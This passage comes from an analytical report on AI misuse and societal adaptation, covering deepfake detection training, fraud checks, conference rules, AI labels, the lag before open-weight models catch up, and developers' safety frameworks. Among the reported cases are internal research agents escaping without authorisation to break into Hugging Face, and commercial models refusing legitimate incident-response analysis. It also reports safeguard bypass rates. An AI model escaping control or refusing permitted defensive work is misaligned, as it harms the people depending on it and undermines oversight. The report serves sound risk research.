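|---|---|---|---|---|
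| First | 74% | 61% | 68% | 64% |
| Repeat | 81% | 68% | 78% | 69% |

In the first experiment, the difference was no longer statistically significant after two weeks. In the repeat, it was still significant, though smaller than on the first day. The benefit of a single short lesson therefore seems to fade, but some of it may last at least two weeks.

A later study found longer-lasting results. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained 524 people to recognise AI-made faces and retested 342 of them after five months. Accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group. However, the main follow-up test reused images that people had already seen, and the study had no untrained group for comparison. People also did well on new images, but these may have been easier or harder than the originals.

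Guo and colleagues also found that training worked best when it covered the generator that made the fakes. People who learned about faces from OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 82% to 94% when judging single images. A general lesson covering five generators left accuracy on GPT-5 faces almost unchanged, at about 76%. For three of the five generators, the general lesson also made people worse at recognising real photographs. Outside an experiment, people rarely know which generator a fraudster used, so they can't choose the matching lesson.

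Before training, people recognised faces from GPT-5 as fake more easily than faces from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. The newer images often looked too polished, while the older ones had small flaws that untrained people missed. Better AI does not always produce more convincing fakes, but developers can correct a visible fault in the next version. Guo and colleagues warn that any fixed list of faults will soon be out of date.

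Other studies of image training have found smaller gains or tested them only briefly. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a short session raised average accuracy by 3.69 percentage points but made people worse at identifying real faces. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports an immediate improvement among 32 professional analysts, who spent an average of 27 seconds on each image, longer than most people look at a picture while scrolling through social media.

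*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* describes a brief course that changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech, but the listeners still couldn't tell it from human speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, practice raised accuracy over successive rounds, so longer training may be more useful.

Experience makes a large difference to how well people detect AI-written text. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and found that they could not reliably distinguish AI-written news from human writing, even when the AI model was small. Accuracy also fell after about 30 judgements as people got tired. But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority vote of five people who often used AI for writing, but had no special training, was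 wrong on only 1 of 300 articles.

Less experienced readers can learn to detect AI-generated text too. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers compared pairs of texts, and those who got immediate feedback became more accurate and better at judging how far to trust their own answers. As more people use AI every day, some will probably learn this without taking a course.

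But writers can also use AI more carefully. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that experts recognised AI text 87.6% of the time. Describing the differences between human and AI text to the models, and asking them to write more like people, fully or partly removed those differences in over half of cases. Experience therefore protects people best against careless users of AI. An assessor who tested readers only on ordinary chatbot output would overestimate how well they could resist a determined manipulator.

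### Checks inside organisations

Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research on telephone scams, which found that people often did what the caller asked even though they were suspicious. A company can reduce this problem by requiring staff to follow a fixed procedure for urgent requests, so that employees don't have to decide alone whether a request is genuine.

Many existing procedures rely on a familiar voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) gives the examples of a bank that authorises transfers by phone and an employee who follows instructions after recognising the boss's voice. It cites an experiment in which three seconds of recorded speech were enough to produce an 85% match to the original speaker. Seeing the caller may not help either, since *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* mentions a $25 million theft through a faked video call.

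A safer procedure is to end the call and ring back on a number the company already holds. This works however convincing the clone becomes, because the fraudster would still have to take over the real person's phone. It also stops human impersonators.

The FBI recommends requiring a second person to approve a payment, but this helps only if that person checks the request independently. If both approvers joined the same faked video call, the second approval would add little.

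A large theft does not show how common such fraud is. If a bank's losses fell after it introduced new checks, the checks might not be the reason, because criminals might have moved to other banks or customers might have made fewer transfers by phone. Comparing similar organisations that gained protection at different times, as with early access to Project Glasswing, would be more informative.

### A conference changes its rules

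Academic conferences have also had to adapt. AI now helps to solve important open problems in theoretical computer science. The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can use AI to produce such results without understanding the problem or its significance. They feared that reviewers would receive too many papers and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own work.

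For its 2027 meeting, STOC limited each author to five submissions. According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, authors also had to give their names, post their papers publicly before the deadline of November 2, 2026, and disclose any substantial use of AI. They then had two weeks to send a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining the work. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

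STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. On November 3, its public list contained 1,665. Some authors may have withdrawn later by failing to send a video, but submissions had roughly doubled despite the rules.

The limit of five papers per author left plenty of room for growth, since 333 people working alone could have submitted all 1,665 papers. There might have been even more submissions without the rules. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had already reported increases of 50% and 66%. STOC's increase was larger, but its deadline came later, when better AI models were available, so the comparison can't show what effect its rules had.

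The number of submissions is also a poor measure of harm, because some of the additional papers probably contain valuable results that STOC would not want to discourage. Its rules, which it describes as experiments, may still succeed if the committee chooses good papers and the speakers understand them. Nobody will know whether that has happened until the conference in June 2027.

The organisers changed their rules between one annual conference and the next, much faster than governments usually pass laws. But the committee had only 99 members, so each would have had about 17 papers to read even if every paper had only one reader. STOC also lets reviewers use AI to check proofs and earlier work if the authors consent, which may help reviewers more than a limit on submissions.

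### Whether labels reduce the influence of AI

The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish certain kinds of AI-made or AI-altered material to label it, and members of the US Congress proposed similar rules in 2023. Labels could reduce harm by preventing people from mistaking a fake for a real recording, or by making them more sceptical of the arguments in AI-written messages.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Everyone read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

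The messages increased support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but it made almost no difference to how far they changed their minds. Compared with no label, it increased the messages' effect by an estimated 0.11 points, with a plausible range from a decrease of 1.73 to an increase of 1.96. Even a decrease of 1.73 points would be less than a fifth of the average effect.

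Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had strong opinions, and their label described the AI model as an expert. A plain label, or a message that depended on a personal story, might have changed the result. Older readers responded less to a message labelled as AI-written than to the same message under a human expert's name. Public attitudes to AI may also have changed since 2024.

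Other experiments have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, and another in which the label made little difference to messages tailored to the reader's personality. In a third, people were more willing to follow legal advice from an AI than from a lawyer, but only when they didn't know the source. Some of these studies asked people to rate the messages, while Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in opinion, which can occur even when a reader gives an AI message a low rating.

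These experiments did not test whether labels stop people from mistaking a fake for a real recording. If the New Hampshire voters had heard at the start of the call that AI had produced the voice, they would have known that Biden was not speaking. But the people who arranged the call wanted to deceive voters, so they had no reason to include a label. Guo and colleagues add that images can lose their labels when people crop them, screenshot them or repost them elsewhere.

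If most honest publishers label their AI material, people may also start to assume that anything without a label is real. AI wrote every message in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, but 39% of the readers who saw no label thought a person had written the one they read. Widespread labelling could increase that share and make unlabelled fakes more convincing.

Punishment, a form of avoidance, can deter people who would never label a fake. The political consultant behind the Biden call was fined $6 million, and the telecommunications company that transmitted it was fined $1 million. Such penalties are less useful against criminals abroad or people investigators cannot identify.

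### What people give up to stay safe

The increase in distrust found in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* would do serious harm if it also happened outside experiments. A recording of an official taking a bribe is useful only if people believe it. If listeners dismiss a third of genuine recordings, the official can more easily claim that the recording is fake. Journalists and victims of crime may have to pay experts to authenticate recordings that people would once have accepted, and statistics on AI-enabled fraud would not include that expense.

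Extra checks take time. A company that makes 10,000 payments a year and spends five minutes confirming each one by phone will use about 833 staff hours a year on those calls. Recording one video for each of the 1,665 papers submitted to STOC would take between 555 and 833 hours, not counting preparation. STOC's authors also lost anonymous review, which can help people without a well-known name or university.

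People are also unequally protected, because some are better than others at detecting AI-generated faces and voices. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found that 35% of people did no better than chance at recognising AI voices, and 13% no better than chance with faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that people with an exceptional memory for faces were better than others at spotting artificial ones. Guo and colleagues found that adults under 25 did better than older people before training, although age did not consistently affect how much people gained from it.

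A large company can pay for a finance department that verifies every request, but an older person living alone may have nobody to ask. This difference matters because a criminal with a voice-cloning tool can call thousands of households and make money even if only a few respond.

People can also avoid harm by giving up something they value. Suppose phone fraud costs the residents of a town £100,000 a year. They stop answering calls from unknown numbers, and their losses fall to £40,000. But they also miss calls from doctors, schools and employers, which costs them the equivalent of £50,000. Losses from fraud have fallen by 60%, but the total cost to residents has fallen by only 10%, to £90,000.

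Some of the cost of adapting may fall on other people. If clinics in the town spend another £20,000 a year rearranging appointments because patients don't answer the phone, the total cost rises to £110,000, which is more than before anyone adapted. Each resident may still be right to ignore unknown callers, because the clinics pay for rearranging the appointments. An assessor who counted only the fraud would conclude that AI had become less harmful, even though its total cost had increased. Leaving out spending on defences that exist only because of AI can lead to the same mistake.

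The same problem affects older measures of safety. Bernardi and colleagues attribute part of the fall in British pedestrian deaths to people's own caution. If a road becomes so dangerous that parents stop letting their children cross it, the accident figures will improve even though the road is no safer and the children can no longer walk to their friends' houses.

To tell whether people have become safer or just more cautious, an assessor can measure how much they still do as well as how often they come to harm. If fraud falls while people answer as many calls and make as many payments as before, their defences have probably improved. If they answer half as many calls and fraud also falls by half, the risk of each answered call has not changed.

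## Whether adaptation arrives before the capability spreads

The main objection to counting adaptation in a risk estimate is that it tends to come too late, when attackers already have the new capability. DNA suppliers, for example, took 10 months to update their screening software, when anyone could already download the AI design tools. If attackers had needed a year to get the tools, 10 months would have been fast enough.

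### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads from the leading models, to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building in safeguards.

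Toner agrees that AI may soon help people attack power grids or make biological weapons. She thinks controlling the most advanced models is feasible, because few organisations can afford the enormous computing resources needed to train them. But controlling a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, gets harder every year because the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

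Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the cost falls. Chips deliver more computing for each dollar, and better algorithms need less computing to reach the same result. They cite estimates that the computing available per dollar doubled about every two years, while the amount needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy halved every nine months. The cost of training after m months is then:

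cost = original cost × 2^(−m/24) × 2^(−m/9)

At those rates, the cost halves about every six and a half months and falls roughly 160-fold in four years. That is fairly close to the observed drop in the cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, which fell about 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If the same rates applied to a language model that cost $100 million to train, a rival could match it for about $8 million after two years and $600,000 after four. Language models may get cheaper at a different rate, but even a much slower decline would eventually let many more groups afford a dangerous capability.

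Attackers rarely have to wait for training to become that cheap, because once a developer has paid to train a model and released its weights, anyone can download it. The length of the buffer therefore depends heavily on how soon someone releases an open-weight model as capable as the leading closed ones.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep their most advanced models private for a while, which delays when attackers get the capability. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example with uplift studies, so that preparation begins sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She wanted governments to use it for projects such as training critical infrastructure operators, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from large cyberattacks.

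### How far open-weight models trail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has estimated the buffer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

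Both ends of the new range come from tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network by itself. On those, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

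Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which did worse. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who tried again a few times when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task.

These results cover only hacking, so they do not show how long the buffer is for biology or fraud. AISI also made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their gap with the leading models may be somewhat smaller than AISI measured. It also warned that the estimate could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April 2026.

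On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but the American government's AI testing centre had also rated GLM-5.3's hacking ability highly in its own assessment, published twelve days earlier. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes GLM-5.3 only as close to Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index that combines several tests and puts GLM-5.3 slightly further behind the leaders. The buffer before this capability spread therefore lasted between five and seven months.

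### Calculating the shortfall

Two short formulas help to show what a lag of this length means. The first gives the time during which attackers have a capability and defenders are not yet ready for it:

exposure = max(0, time to deploy the defence − time for the capability to spread)

Both periods start when the capability first appears in a leading model. If the capability takes 4 to 7 months to spread and the defence takes 12 months to deploy, attackers have the capability for 5 to 8 months before the defence is ready. With the earlier lag of 6 to 10 months, they would have had it for 2 to 6 months, so defenders who worked at the same speed in both years would have become less safe.

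The "max" in the formula means that exposure cannot fall below zero. A company that deploys its defence in three months has no exposure, but its spare month or more does not reduce the exposure of a hospital that needs 12 months. If a good forecast lets the hospital start work three months before the capability appears, however, its exposure falls from 5–8 months to 2–5 months.

Attackers can exploit even a short period of exposure. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

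The second formula measures the shortfall in capability instead of time. If capability grows at a steady rate g and defences are always designed for the AI of L months ago, then:

gap = g × L

Suppose a model's ability to carry out attacks rises by 2 points a month on some scale, and defences lag by 6 months. Defenders are then ready for attacks 12 points weaker than the ones they face. If progress speeds up to 4 points a month and the lag stays at 6 months, the gap grows to 24 points. Defenders would have to cut the lag to 3 months to keep the gap at 12 points.

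AI models have improved at hacking very quickly. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports the results on the hardest so far, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. AISI had turned off the newer models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do.

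The gap formula needs a scale on which equal increases in capability mean equal increases in danger, and no such scale exists. A small improvement could add a lot of danger if it lets a model finish an attack that it previously almost finished, while a large one could add little if ordinary precautions stop both the old attack and the new one. The formula is still useful for checking the common reassurance that defenders are "keeping up." A company that says this may mean only that L has not grown, but if g has grown, defenders are falling further behind.

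### Release, access and protection

AISI's estimate measures the time between the releases of two models. Attackers do not necessarily get a capability on the day an open-weight model comes out, so that figure should not go straight into the exposure formula. Commey separates the release lag from the time a particular group needs to get an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and from the time defenders need to put working protection in place.

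A skilled group might get a substitute before any open-weight release by stealing a model, buying access through an intermediary or training a copy on another model's answers. Other people might get one much later. In July 2026, eleven days after announcing its Kimi K3 model, Moonshot AI published the parameters for anyone to download. But it recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run the model, so few people could use it on their own equipment.

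Protection is a separate matter again. Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender puts it in place before an attacker gets a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the defender's private access in years, 1/μ is the average number of years it takes to deploy protection, and 1/λ is the average number of years it takes an attacker to get a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, deployment takes two years on average, substitution takes three months, and private access lasts one year. The defender succeeds 11% of the time. Even permanent private access would barely help, because the chance of success cannot exceed one in nine.

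Subtracting the average substitution time from the average deployment time makes defenders look safer than they are, because one defender's early finish cannot make up for another's late one. If deployment takes 12 months on average and substitution takes 6, with unlimited private access, the subtraction gives 6 months of exposure. In Commey's model, the defender finishes first a third of the time and has no exposure. In the other two-thirds of cases, the defender needs another 12 months on average after the attacker is ready, so the average exposure across all cases is 8 months.

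That result depends on the unrealistic assumption that a defender's chance of finishing in the next month never changes. In Commey's model, a defender who has worked for a year is therefore no closer to finishing than one who started yesterday. Real organisations make progress, but some also get stuck, as many open-source maintainers have, and a simple subtraction doesn't account for those that do.

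Withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers. If skilled attackers take six months on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders take two years, then after one year 61% of the defenders will still lack a substitute, compared with 14% of the attackers. Withholding still stops unskilled attackers, who are unlikely to find a substitute. Whether it reduces total harm depends on how much damage each group of attackers would do with the model and how much protection the defenders would build with it.

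Commey compared four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions: permanent control by the developer, early access for defenders followed by public release, immediate open release with safeguards, and immediate open release with few restrictions. Each policy was best under some combinations. Permanent control did well when misuse was severe and attackers were slow to find substitutes, and it was best in 8% to 32% of cases, depending on how wide a range of assumptions Commey allowed. Commey treats the inputs as illustrations because nobody has measured how long attackers take to get substitutes or how long defenders take to turn access into protection, and a release lag of four to seven months doesn't measure either of these.

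### A game between developer, defender and attacker

Landolt and colleagues modeled the same problem as a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and decides whether to release a new model to both sides at once, reserve it for the defender for a chosen number of weeks, or withhold it from both. The defender and the attacker then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weeks, each taking one action a week.

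The defender must take the usual steps from finding a flaw to releasing a patch, while the attacker works on an exploit. The attacker can use a finished exploit every week, though it does less damage as more people install the patch. Most steps can fail, and the chance of success each week depends on which AI model the player has. Landolt and colleagues solve the game by working backwards from the last week, so that both sides always make their best move.

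Landolt and colleagues estimated how quickly patches are installed from an industry report, which put the average time to fix a flaw at 63 days, or nine rounds of the game. Nobody has measured the chances of success, so they asked a panel of five simulated experts, all OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer, to estimate them from test results and the developers' documents. The panel put the weekly chance of building an exploit at 4% with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and at 26% with Mythos Preview. Its estimates for writing a patch were 9% and 31%.

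With these estimates it is possible to work out how long each side would take on average to deal with a single flaw, leaving aside exploits built from patches:

| Models | Exploit ready | Patch released | Patch fully installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks | 43.7 weeks |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 19.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 19.2 weeks |

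When the attacker and defender both use GPT-4o, the patch comes out before the exploit is ready, and everyone has installed it about 4 weeks after. When both use Mythos Preview, the exploit comes first, and 12 weeks pass before everyone has the patch. AI makes both sides much faster at their own work but doesn't speed up installation, which grows from about a fifth of the defender's total time to almost half. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the patch comes out first again.

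The full game, in which the two sides compete over two flaws, gives these results:

| Models | Attack frequency | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 0.27 | −13.79 |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 0.34 | −13.22 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | −9.47 |

The score roughly measures damage, with −1 equal to the damage an attacker does in one week if nobody has the patch. Giving both sides a far better model made attacks about a quarter more frequent and reduced damage by only 4%. Keeping the attacker one model behind reduced damage by 28% compared with equal access. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having better AI than attackers, but gain very little when both sides improve together.

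They also calculated that the developer should reserve Mythos Preview for defenders for 24 weeks, which would preserve most of the benefit. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, so that period would have ended on September 22. By then GLM-5.3 was already public. Defenders got almost the whole recommended period, yet by November open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The defender in the game has two or three flaws to fix and works on them every week, whereas real maintainers received thousands of reports and had other things to do.

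The panel is the weakest part of the work because its members are five copies of one language model. They share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. To test the effect of uncertainty, Landolt and colleagues varied each estimate at random, with larger variations where the simulated experts disagreed more. Early access for defenders remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of these trials. But because they varied each estimate separately, the test would not reveal whether the panel had overrated every defensive skill at once.

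The recommended period is even less certain. It depends on how much the developer loses by delaying release. Landolt and colleagues had no data on that loss, so they chose a value at which the decision was not obvious. With one flaw instead of two, the best period falls from 24 weeks to 12. They describe the result as a strategy rather than a precise duration.

Some of the game's simplifications favour the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got. Others exaggerate the damage, since the attacker never worries about cost or arrest. For timing, a more serious simplification is that the attacker can get the new model only from its developer. In reality a competitor can release a similar model, and the defender's advantage ends that day, whatever the original developer had planned.

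The general conclusion is more believable than any of the numbers, because it follows from the extra steps that a patch requires. The same reasoning suggests that defenders could gain most by improving those steps. Among the skills in the game, testing and writing patches had the greatest effect on the outcome. If people installed patches within about two weeks instead of nine, attackers would gain nothing by studying the patches.

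### When defenders can act first

A common reply to the objection about lag is that attackers with open-weight models are always using last year's technology, while defenders can use this year's. Toner mentions the argument that defenders could use a future GPT-6 against hackers who have only GPT-5. She thinks this can sometimes work as one part of using the buffer well.

Pilz and colleagues give a reason to expect leading AI companies to stay ahead. The improvements that let a small group match an old model for less money also let a rich company train a better one without spending more. Leading companies have also increased their spending faster than others. So the best models keep improving even as older capabilities spread, and a defender with access to the best models can look for flaws before attackers can find them.

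Fast progress can even help here, because the gap formula also applies to attackers if L is the lag between the leading models and the ones they can get. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in the simulated company attack, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model less than seven months older, so the leaders had moved about 17 steps ahead in well under a year. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) rated it significantly below the newest closed models. The later steps are harder, so the difference in ability is probably larger than the counts suggest.

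This advantage makes a defender safer only if the defender finishes the work before attackers catch up, as Mozilla did with the flaws it found in Firefox. The reply is also strongest for defences that stay useful. A repaired flaw stays fixed when attackers get better models, although they may find others. But an AI system that monitors for intruders has to keep outperforming the attacker's AI, so the defender has to keep paying for the newest model.

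Defenders also need a model that will do the work. Commey describes a July 2026 incident in which an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The response team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. Nobody has compared how well the different models would have done, but the more capable closed models gave the team no advantage in this incident.

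In some fields, a better model may not help defenders enough. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that defenders with a superior model could not stop someone using a weaker one. A better model's advantage also shrinks if a task has a ceiling. Once a cheap model can write a phishing email that fools almost everyone, a better model cannot write a much more convincing one, so the defender's lead in general ability is a poor guide to who will win.

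The months after GLM-5.3's release were an early test of these arguments. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing, a little over a month after the model's parameters came out, that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that even an accidental open release of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing problems without causing a disaster. In October, a wave of critical flaws came to light, along with reports of more hacks. On October 30 he still largely held his view, but he said he was nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word.

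Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. To exploit a flaw in Firefox, for example, attackers must get people to visit a malicious website. Attackers need time to turn a new model into working operations, just as defenders need time to turn it into protection, so the buffer is somewhat longer than release dates indicate. This delay makes a first month with few attacks weak evidence that defenders were ready. The October disclosures are also hard to interpret, since a flaw may become public because a defender found and fixed it. Successful attacks, and how long the victims had gone without installing an available patch, would be better evidence.

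### Very fast progress

Toner does not claim that her approach will work. If AI advances very quickly, society might have to deal with several new kinds of attack at once, during economic disruption and international crises. She does not rate its chances highly in that case.

A simple calculation shows why the number of new threats matters as well as the speed of each response. On average, the number of dangerous capabilities that attackers have and defenders are not ready for is:

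new dangerous capabilities per year × exposure for each, in years

If a new capability appears every two years and each one leaves society exposed for six months, society faces a threat it isn't prepared for about a quarter of the time. With four new capabilities a year, it faces two such threats at any given moment, even if defenders respond to each one as quickly as before. They would probably respond more slowly, because the same security teams, laboratories and officials would have to deal with all of them.

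The buffer can also disappear. Toner worries that somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Attackers would then have the capability on the day it first appeared. Nobody could withdraw the open-weight models, which is why AISI describes the risk of misuse from releasing them as persistent and irreversible.

### Harms that cannot be reversed

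People usually adapt to a new danger after it has hurt someone. Banks change their procedures after a fraud, and software companies fix flaws that criminals have used. This works when each incident does little harm compared with the later ones it helps prevent. Suppose a new kind of fraud costs a country £10 million in its first year, and banks learn enough to cut the losses by 80% in every later year. Over five years the losses come to £18 million instead of £50 million, so adapting prevents 64% of the harm.

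Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, and that society's response to the first attack would prevent any others. The expected number of attacks over ten years is 0.1 without any learning and 0.096 with perfect learning after the first. Learning prevents only about 4% of the expected deaths because most of them come from the first attack. If the first event would be permanent and total, such as human extinction, learning from it prevents nothing.

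Defences against such harms have to be ready before the first one occurs. This makes forecasting, the second of Toner's ways to lengthen the buffer, much more important for biological weapons than for fraud. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments watch for capabilities that heavily favour attackers and prepare to restrict their spread early, instead of relying on defences alone. Commey's model includes a separate penalty for permanent losses. A high enough penalty can make continued control better than open release however quickly attackers find substitutes, but the model does not determine how high it should be.

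### Loss of control

Toner excludes loss of control from her argument. The adaptation buffer is a variation on how societies have usually coped with new technologies that give dangerous individuals more power, a problem they have long experience with. She is much less confident that adaptation would help with machines more capable than people, because societies have no experience of them.

Society has some time to prepare for misuse because the first organisation to have a dangerous capability is usually a company that does not intend to misuse it, and attackers have to wait for the capability to spread. If the danger comes from the AI system itself, it is present as soon as the developer trains the model, perhaps months before the public hears of it, and society is exposed for the whole time it takes to deploy a defence.

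The attack on Hugging Face was a small example. According to Commey's account of OpenAI's investigation, the main cause was an internal-only research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Its agents worked together without authorisation, reached the internet and broke into another company's systems. No criminal had obtained the model, and a release lag could not have given Hugging Face time to prepare. The damage was limited, so both companies could investigate and change their practices. They might not have that opportunity with a more capable system that avoided detection or resisted correction.

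Defenders also can't count on having better AI than the attacker if the best model is the one out of control. They would have to rely on weaker models, or on copies of the same model that might share its faults. The protections that could work in time are mostly ones the developer has to put in place before or during training and testing, such as limits on what the model can access and people who can shut it down. Because these safeguards aren't societal adaptation, better patches, DNA screening and public awareness since 2023 give an assessor little reason to lower an estimate of the risk from an out-of-control model.

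## How a moving baseline can be gamed, and what limits that

Society's defences affect the risk from misuse, so someone has to judge how much they reduce it. At present, the company that wants to release the model usually does this. It picks the baseline, estimates how far defences have improved and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Competition gives it a reason to decide quickly and in its own favour.

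### What company policies allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models in some way when judging risk.

The most detailed clause was in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which says OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer produces a model with a dangerous capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

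Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but may still lower the security around a model that has similar capabilities to public models with weaker security. Microsoft compares a model with the tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon compares a model with public research and "existing tools, such as internet search", which might or might not include other AI models.

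Meta's test is the most permissive as written. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Two equally dangerous models could therefore both stay below the threshold, because an attacker who lost one could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and still gives the best models of 2023 as its example of a comparison for novel chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic may also justify going ahead with a "marginal risk analysis", which it defines as an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risk other AI systems unavoidably pose. If it relies partly on this argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must explain four things:

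- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it and then inform the board and the trust.

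These extra conditions apply only to arguments about other companies' AI. If Anthropic argued that its model had become less dangerous because hospitals had patched their computers, the argument would not meet Anthropic's definition of a marginal risk analysis, and the usual two people could approve the report.

The other companies' clauses also have little to say about society's defences:

| Company | Date of framework | Comparison with other AI | Society's defences |
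|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Models of 2023 for one threshold; competitors' models when deciding whether to go ahead | No specific provision |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Less protected models from other developers | Not in the clause |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | Not in the clause |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether the harm could happen without this model | Not in the clause |
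| Microsoft | February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | "Societal and institutional factors" |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Existing tools, possibly including AI | Not in the clause |

Microsoft considers societal and institutional factors that affect whether and how a hazard leads to harm. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that developers consider "societal resilience" when making deployment decisions. So companies seem to give some credit for adaptation, but their frameworks do not explain how they calculate that credit.

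### Ways to bend the comparison

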